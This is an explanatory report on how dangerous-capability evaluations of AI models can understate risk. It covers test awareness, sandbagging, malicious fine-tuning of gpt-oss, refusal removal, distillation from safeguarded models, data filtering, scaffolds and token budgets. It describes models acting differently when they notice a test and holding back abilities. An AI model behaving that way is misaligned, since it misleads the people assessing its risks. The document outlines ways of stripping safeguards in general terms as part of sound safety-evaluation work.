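Developers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested is distorting a particular result. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks by its own staff and found 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour with Astra than with Sol. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown any awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so the difference didn't depend on the cases where the models had openly noticed the test.

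But this method finds only awareness that a model puts into words. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, argues that such remarks should peak when models are clever enough to notice a test but not clever enough not to mention it. After that, a falling rate could be bad news. Anthropic's measure fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though Anthropic warned that other analyses complicated the result. The rate has since risen in some models. Anthropic found it significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, also by thezvi, reports that it was higher for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7 and Mythos, although one set of data, which Anthropic thought was wrong, showed the opposite.

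### How far careful testing closes the gap

Testers can avoid much of this error. Before METR runs its main tests, it tries the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough computation to finish, and people review any runs that look like cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. If a company gives outside testers only three days, their evidence is unlikely to be as good.

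In the invented example, raising the share of dangerous models that the tests catch from 50% to 80% cut the chance of a wrong "below" result from 12% to 5%. Experiments with password-locked models suggest that fine-tuning on good examples could produce a similar improvement for abilities that experts can demonstrate. Better testing before release can't remove the separate problem of people making a model more capable afterward with new tools or further training.

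If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company either to use elicitation that overcomes this or to base its judgement on a conservative upper bound of what the model would have scored without sandbagging. This is sensible, because a low score shouldn't count in favour of a model that is known to hold back. OpenAI applied a similar idea to the simpler problem of refusals when it scored them as correct answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

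Caution of this kind leads to more false warnings. Suppose the company in the example lowered its threshold so that the tests caught 95% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. It would miss only 10 dangerous models instead of 40, and the chance that a "below" result was wrong would fall to just under 2%. But it would put unnecessary safeguards on 240 harmless models instead of 80, and more than half of its warnings would be false.

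The rule doesn't say how to calculate the upper bound, and sometimes the result is useless. METR's estimates for Sol illustrate this, although the problem there was cheating, not sandbagging. A company that used the highest estimate as a precaution would have had to plan for a time horizon of more than 270 hours, in a range where METR doesn't trust its own measurements.

A developer could get a more useful bound on its model's true score by measuring how much of a hidden ability its testers can recover. It could lock an ability behind a password in a copy of the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with smaller models, and give the copy to a testing team that doesn't know the password. Suppose the team reliably recovers at least 80% of the hidden score. If the real model then scores 30% on a test with an indicative threshold of 50%, its true score could be as high as 37.5% (30 ÷ 0.8),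 which is still below the threshold. If the team recovers only half of the hidden score, the true score could be 60%, and the developer should treat the model as over the threshold. The calculation is reliable only if the locked ability is at least as hard to recover as any ability the developer fears the real model might be hiding.

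## How far fine-tuning can raise a model's capability

Testers fine-tune a model to find out what it can already do. After release, other people may be able to fine-tune it too, and some will have better data than the testers or will want to cause harm. Their training can remove the model's refusals, which gives them access to abilities it already had. It can also teach the model new skills in a dangerous field, making it more capable than the version the developer tested.

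Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but a sound test of a version without refusals already accounts for that. Safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around existing abilities. However, testing the finished model can't show what it would learn from another month of training. To find out, the developer has to do some of that training itself.

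If a model answers better after fine-tuning, it may have learned something new or become better at using what it already knew, and it can be hard to tell which. A release decision should depend on whether the developer's tests included that kind of fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used fine-tuning to try to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before publishing it in August 2025. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third category, because the model was not close to the High capability threshold there and they thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to raise its capability much.

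The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, so an attacker with $1 million could buy almost a quarter as much computation as the original training used. Anthropic's 2023 rule covered improvements costing less than 1% of a model's training, which in this case is about $42,000.

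Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and they found that this training could leave its general abilities intact. They then trained it to be more skilled at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised using a web browser and trained on specialist data, including extra material on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

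They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High in both fields. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert level | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making biological threats | About 20% | Above experts | Lower |
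| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Below experts | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below experts | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below experts | Lower |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Most of them, by OpenAI's estimate | Little or no gain from training | About three points lower |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | All of them, by OpenAI's estimate | 0% | Equal, at 0% |

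Biology scores rose substantially, but most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, and after the training it scored above the expert level. A version that didn't refuse would have shown much of that ability without specialist training. On protocols, the model still fell short of experts after training on material chosen to fix that weakness.

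SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. The model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too soon on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these skills, and training on a few hundred more challenges did little to improve them. The researchers also tried training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and several ways of using repeated attempts, but none of these methods added more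 than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded on the cyber ranges when given hints, but the model card says that none did. Both report zero success without hints, and success without hints is OpenAI's main measure.

### How the study affected the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cyber even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

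Outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method first and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. As a result, the company added training data on debugging protocols and a new test whose material wasn't available online.

OpenAI also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what other open models could already do. On most biology tests, at least one other open model scored close to gpt-oss. The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same malicious training. They concluded that the marginal risk was small, but warned that a series of such releases could gradually bring open models to the High threshold.

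The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because a model slightly weaker than o3 could still be close to the High threshold. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model's failure to reach expert level on protocols is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how OpenAI classified another model.

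Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full potential. Their training data was small and had gaps. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real zero-day exploits. They used simple scaffolds and did not go back to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of that text, and an attacker who put it back might raise the model's capability further than they did.

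So the "worst case" in the paper's title is the worst that one skilled team achieved. Still, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Refusals that last ten minutes

Someone who only wants an open model to stop refusing needs far less than the millions OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend. In a test reported in May 2026, the Financial Times used free software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The software's creator said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

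He also said that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded them 13 million times. Those are his own figures, and one person can download a model many times. But the number of altered models on Hugging Face also suggests that the practice is widespread. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the site listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The number has since passed 8,000. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said the job once required a senior data scientist, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could do it.

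Many people have harmless reasons for wanting an "uncensored" model. Security researchers use these models in their work, and police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, partly because no company can see how people use downloaded models. In one case, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives.

A high refusal rate is almost no evidence that an open-weight model is protected against a determined attacker. Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own models rigorously before launch. A model whose refusals have been removed isn't necessarily dangerous, though, because it may still answer difficult questions badly.

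### Fine-tuning as a paid service

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its weights. The training runs on systems the company controls, so the company can inspect the data, test the resulting model and close the customer's account.

These controls don't always work. Casper and colleagues point out that several research teams have used such services to expose weaknesses in models' protections. They also say that companies still have no reliable way to detect customers who disguise harmful training data.

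If a model's release depends on its refusals, as it may for a model at High, this is a serious weakness. It matters much less if the developer has soundly tested a refusal-free version of the model and found it below the threshold, but the developer still has to consider what customers could teach the model. OpenAI's rules account for this by listing fine-tuning access as a change that can call for a new assessment. To make that assessment realistic, testers could fine-tune the model through the service as a customer would, using specialist data and the most training the service allows.

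### Why another model might gain more

Fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss, but it may add more to other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with some of the best methods available, and Wallace and colleagues then used the same kinds of methods to attack it. They expected targeted improvements rather than a dramatic change.

Fine-tuning may add much more capability to a model that has had less training. If a company spends heavily on pre-training but does little afterwards to teach its model to reason, use tools or work through long tasks, an outsider with better methods could supply the missing training. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, raised performance significantly above a model's advertised level. The possible gain therefore depends on how far the developer's training fell short of the best that others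 can do, which a developer with weak methods cannot easily measure.

Even a well-trained model may have had little practice in a particular field. OpenAI's cyber training used only 264 challenges, and Wallace and colleagues name the size of their training data as a limitation. GLM-5.3 scored very well at finding software flaws after Z.ai trained it specifically for that. The score doesn't show how much that training added, and Z.ai is a major developer, not an amateur with a downloaded model. Still, the result makes it risky to treat the small gain in OpenAI's study as a limit on what cyber training can achieve.

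These differences also matter for OpenAI's policy, which exempts most derived versions of a model rated below High from further safeguards. The gpt-oss study supports that policy for modest changes to a heavily trained model, but gives much less support for it when someone takes a lightly trained model and trains it intensively in a dangerous field.

### Learning from a stronger model

Attackers can also use a strong model to teach a weaker one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) trained open models on harmless-looking answers from more capable closed models, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The open models improved, and greater willingness to answer can't explain the improvement because their refusals had been removed before this training.

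They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

Share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (stronger model's score − score before)

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%. When the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers from a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, its score rose by 71.1% of the original gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

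Some invented scores show why the newer teacher matters. Suppose the open model starts at 30, the older Claude scores 80, and the developer considers 60 dangerous. Closing 38.8% of the gap with the older teacher takes the open model to 49.4, which is below the threshold. Closing 71.1% with the newer one takes it to 65.6. The open model's developer could have tested it thoroughly with the best teacher available, correctly found that it stayed below 60, and published it. A better closed model released later would make that finding out of date, and the developer couldn't withdraw the copies people already had.

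Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether a strong teacher was necessary. Training the open model on chemistry textbooks or its own answers improved it little or made it worse. The teacher's safeguards did reduce the gain from training. In one comparison, training on harmless answers closed 33.7% of the gap, about a third less than the 50.9% closed by training on openly harmful ones. Using a better teacher more than made up for this reduction.

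Stricter filtering of the teacher did not stop the researchers. One heavily guarded system at first refused almost all of their harmless chemistry questions. After changing the questions, they obtained enough answers to train Llama 3.3 about as well as with an unguarded teacher (49.0% of the gap, against 47.2%). But the gain shrank quickly when the harmless material came from less closely related subjects. A company might therefore need to restrict only a fairly narrow range of questions, or reserve them for customers whose identity it has checked. Either measure would inconvenience people with ordinary reasons to ask.

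The measured gains are in the quality of written answers, as judged by another AI model. The AI judge agreed with human specialists in chemical weapons 88% of the time about which of two answers was better. But it marked answers down for only about half of the mistakes researchers had planted. One wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure, so closing 40% of the gap in scores doesn't mean coming 40% closer to a working weapon. The trained models were also generally still weaker than the best closed models.

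Llama 3.3 is now an old model. Recent open models may have less to gain from such training because their developers have trained them harder, but the teacher models available for them are also better than Claude 4 Opus. Kaunismaa and colleagues recommend that developers of open models test for this kind of improvement before release and allow for stronger teachers later, but nobody has shown how large that allowance should be.

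### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to limit how much fine-tuning raises its model's capability. Fine-tuning easily restores knowledge that safety training has only hidden, so some researchers try to keep a model from learning it in the first place.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. They then compared the filtered models with one trained on the unfiltered data, using a public test of related but harmless knowledge to avoid handling real weapons information.

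The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters, on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protections added after pre-training.

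The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training. Under the 1% rule in Anthropic's 2023 policy, an attacker could use about 5.5 billion tokens, or 18 times as many, if each token costs the same to train on. The experiment shows that filtering raises the cost of an attack, but it doesn't show that the filtered models would still lack the removed knowledge after fine-tuning at the 1% level.

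In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Stephen Casper said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. Casper and colleagues are more careful in a later paper, where they write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this burdensome. They add that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

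OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without this reduction in biology data. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the reduction. Because the reduction seemed to have made little difference, they suggested that an attacker who restored the missing text might not quickly gain much.

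The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole body of knowledge, whereas OpenAI left half of several datasets in place, and a large model can learn a lot from that half. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for entire scientific fields than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

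Some developers of specialised models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. In The Irish Times, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised the concern that a chatbot trained without dangerous material might fail to recognise when someone is using it for harm.

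Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data also does little good if the user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it was placed in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Adding circuit breaking, which they used to disrupt the model's processing of forbidden subjects, helped against supplied documents, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such documents. A developer that relies on filtering therefore needs to test its model with the missing information supplied.

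### Making the training itself harder

Other defences try to make a finished model resist harmful fine-tuning. Their inventors often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same defences, none has withstood more than about several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer's own claim of tamper resistance is therefore weak evidence until outsiders have tried to break the defence.

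Newer work uses pre-training to make a model harder to fine-tune for dangerous tasks. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model, at intervals, to become worse at predicting it. With a model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject, and the model was tiny by current standards, so developers can't yet assume the same protection for a large one.

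If computing time costs an attacker so little, the harder part may be finding good training material. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but they may not need that expertise themselves if the model is open-weight, because one expert could do the training and publish the result for them to download.

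## How far tools, scaffolds and more computation raise capability

People can also raise a model's capability without changing its parameters. A better scaffold can let it run programs, search the web or keep more of its earlier work available, and more computation lets it work longer. The same model can therefore get very different scores with different scaffolds and amounts of computation.

OpenAI defines its Critical capability level in biology and cybersecurity partly by what a model can do with tools, so a low score without tools is weak evidence that a model is below that level.

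### How small improvements add up

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps finishes the task only 11% of the time (0.8^10). If better tools raise its success rate at each step to 95%, it finishes 60% of the time. The proportional gain is even larger for a longer task, such as one with 32 steps.

| Success at each step | Finishes a ten-step task | Finishes a 32-step task |
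|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

A scaffold can produce such a gain without further training. Suppose it lets the 80% model check whether a step worked and try once more if it didn't. A step now fails only if both tries fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the model completes 96% of steps and finishes the ten-step task 66% of the time. This assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first and that the first failure did no lasting damage.

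Tools help most when they improve the step a model is worst at. If a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of nine steps but only 10% of the time at the tenth, it finishes the task about 6% of the time. A search tool that supplies a missing fact could raise the tenth step to 95%, and the model would then finish about 60% of the time. A tester who scored the ten skills separately would see only one score improve, and might not notice that the model had become almost ten times as likely to finish the whole task. But if the model can't do the tenth step at all, help with the other nine won't let it finish.

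### An early attempt to measure the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a test of general knowledge don't represent the same amount of progress. So they asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

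Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. In one case, a six-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a version of it trained to judge solutions picked the one most likely to be right. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that didn't use this method. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26.

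Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised capability more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some raised it more than a twentyfold increase would. They were usually cheap to set up, though some made every answer much more expensive.

| Improvement | Gain on the benchmarks used | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
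|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Getting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | About 10 times |
| An agent that tests its code and learns from failures | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 | About 0.05% | About 200 times |

An improvement worth a factor of five would use up most of the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and one worth a factor of 20 would be more than three times the size of the buffer. However, an improvement would count against the buffer only if the testers had left it out, and most of the improvements in the survey helped with a narrow range of tasks.

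The figures are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they noted that a method's inventors tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. A very high gain may also mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. For one combination of methods on a set of mathematics problems, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they took as a sign that the formula had broken down. They suspected that combined improvements would add less than their separate gains suggest, but had too little data to check.

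Developers now train models to reason step by step, so today's test scores already include some of these gains. But Davidson and colleagues noticed that larger models often benefited more than smaller ones, and they expected new improvements to become possible as models grew. More recent results mostly support them.

### A browser, a terminal and a new rating

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code in a terminal and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent used a new model in the same family as o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in biology, but it treated ChatGPT agent as High, the first time it had done so for biology, and switched on the safeguards required at that level.

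Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (Fortune, 2025). But on a set of questions that only a small number of biologists in the world could answer, ChatGPT agent got about four out of ten right, compared with 1.5 out of ten for o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

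The tools may not explain all of that rise, because OpenAI had also trained a new model. If a model with a browser finds the answer to a test question online, its score no longer shows whether it could have worked the answer out, and OpenAI warned that some of the results might be too high for this reason. But for someone trying to make a weapon, a correct answer the model found is as useful as one it worked out. The inflated scores mislead mainly when the model has found the test's own answers, because an attacker's particular problem has no answer key online.

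The rating of o3 may well have been right for the model as OpenAI tested it, but OpenAI couldn't infer from that rating how to rate a related model with more tools.

### Two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a cleaner test of what the scaffold contributes, because the model didn't change. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions, and the score compares the model with people who played the same games. When Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with one harness (the scaffold a tester uses to run a model through a test) and 99.9% with another.

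ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses the record of the game when it gets too long, so that the model can continue.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
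|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The first run cost about $19,000 and the second about $26,000, so in this case a better scaffold raised the score while using less computation.

OpenAI had found out why two months earlier, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old record instead of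 cutting it off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and has decided to publish both kinds of score from now on. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a customer can do with the model. Someone estimating danger needs the Provider Adapter score, since any developer can use the same settings.

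The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. Mistakes like this could also affect safety ratings, because developers sometimes judge a new model partly by how far it outperforms an older one. The Next Web adds that Nvidia built a harness that let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, clear every level. So a company that didn't make the model can find a large improvement, though Nvidia is a very capable company.

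Puzzle games are unrelated to weapons, and there is no reason to expect a better harness to add 37 points to a biology test. But a model that forgets what it has already tried would do worse at any long task, including a cyberattack.

### Scores that rise with the budget

Testers also usually limit the number of tokens a model can read and write, and a model that reaches the limit fails the task. Until recently, the limit made little difference, because models got stuck long before they reached it. But UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than testers normally set, as UK AISI reported in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

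About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase that could take it over a capability threshold. That is a little over five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, getting from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens.

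A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average, and always less than $60. But testers need many runs. At that average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. An attacker interested in a single target could spend the same money on one task.

A later study, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, explains why a fixed token limit hides the most worrying abilities first. A model needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks, which are the most like a complete attack.

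UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records the first success, in April 2026. With 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

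The token budget also changes estimates of the time horizon. On UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the best models with 2.5 million tokens could do work that takes a person about two hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours. The longer figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite in May 2026 took 12 hours, and the estimate probably extends beyond anything the models did.

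UK AISI knew that its smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens understated what models could do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that UK AISI kept this limit so that it could compare old models with new ones, and because the newest models succeeded too often without a limit for it to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. The limit is reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer that used the same figures to show that its model was below a threshold would be counting as failures some tasks that the model could solve with more tokens.

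### Trying again until something works

A large budget can pay for one long run or for many shorter ones. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries is 92%:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 = 0.92

Real tries are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it the same way next time. In an extreme case, a model with a 5% success rate could always solve the same one task in 20 and never solve the others, so 50 tries would be no better than one.

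Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they studied gpt-oss. They used a formula with an extra term, α, that makes later tries count for less:

Chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one try. If α is 1, the tries are independent and the formula is the same as before. If p is 5% and α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 50 tries are equivalent to about seven independent ones, so the chance of success is 30%. Reaching 92% would take 2,500 tries.

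Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that it would take 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate. If tries were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, 27 would be enough. gpt-oss needs more partly because each new try tends to repeat old mistakes. Some challenges are also much harder than others, and a model can't reach 75% by solving the easy ones over and over. The estimate depends on how well the fitted curve holds, so it is a better guide to the scale of the effort than to the exact number of tries.

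Whether 367 tries are too many for an attacker depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can run it on their own computer, where nobody sees the failures, and can check automatically whether an attack worked. UK AISI's long runs with other models cost $10 each, and at that price 367 tries would cost less than $4,000. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker might do this.

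Breaking into a live system is different, because each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Even if each failure had only a 1% chance of being noticed, the defenders would notice at least one of 367 failures 97% of the time. In biology, checking whether an answer is right may take weeks of laboratory work, so having 367 different answers could be of little use.

Repeated short attempts also can't replace a long one. Thirty attempts at The Last Ones with 1 million tokens each would use the same total as one attempt with 30 million, but based on UK AISI's evidence, all thirty would run out of tokens before finishing.

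### When extra help does little

The gpt-oss study also provides the best evidence that tools and computation don't always help. Browsing helped the model in biology but barely helped it in cybersecurity. When the researchers had gpt-oss suggest several next actions at each step of a hacking challenge and choose the best one, its performance improved only slightly. Using more computation in this way works only if the model can tell a good action from a bad one.

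In a similar experiment in biology, several copies of the model answered each multiple-choice question, and the most common answer counted. Adding more copies didn't raise the score. This method can correct occasional slips, but if the model is missing a piece of knowledge, most of the copies will get the question wrong.

UK AISI found a similar limit on HealthBench, a medical test, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit, and least when feedback is late or unreliable. UK AISI's earlier post also mentions METR results suggesting that very large budgets may not help with every kind of software task.

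So the cyber results would be a poor guide to how much extra computation helps in biology, where much of the feedback comes from a laboratory. A browser might still help a lot there, because it gives the model information it lacked rather than extra computation.

The gpt-oss results also have limits. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds, and they cite other researchers who got better results by having one model divide the work among several others. They also tested gpt-oss in August 2025, whereas UK AISI saw the larger gains in models released from November 2025 onwards. UK AISI's evidence is therefore more relevant to a developer about to release a model in late 2026.

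### What a tester can do about it

A developer should test the system it plans to sell, with the same tools, memory settings and limits that customers will have. It should also test the model with the best scaffold it can build, since customers will build their own. A plain harness, such as ARC Prize's Standard harness, is useful for comparing models, but a low score on it doesn't show that the product is below the threshold if the product will give the model better memory.

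The developer should then publish the model's scores at several budgets. Suppose a model solves 12% of a set of tasks with two million tokens, 20% with 10 million and 21% with 50 million. Its score has almost stopped rising, so a larger budget would probably add little. If it solved 28% with 50 million, its score would still be rising, and the developer would know only that the model could solve at least 28%. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving harder tasks, so that testers know how large a budget they need. It also wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, time and cost. Some already do, but in March 2026 the practice was not yet consistent.

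Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, one success costs $200. Readers can compare that figure with what a particular attacker could afford, which is hard to do with a percentage. The cost will fall as tokens get cheaper, so developers should test at budgets that look extravagant today.

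A developer also needs to test again when the system changes. Under OpenAI's rules, a new tool, a longer memory, a higher token limit or an update to the model itself could each be significant enough to call for a new assessment. A month after UK AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but the newer version also finished a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never finished that one.

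Retesting helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it if a new scaffold makes it dangerous. The developer has to allow for better scaffolds and more computation before release, by requiring the model to score further below the threshold than a closed model would need to.

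## What jailbreaks change and what they do not

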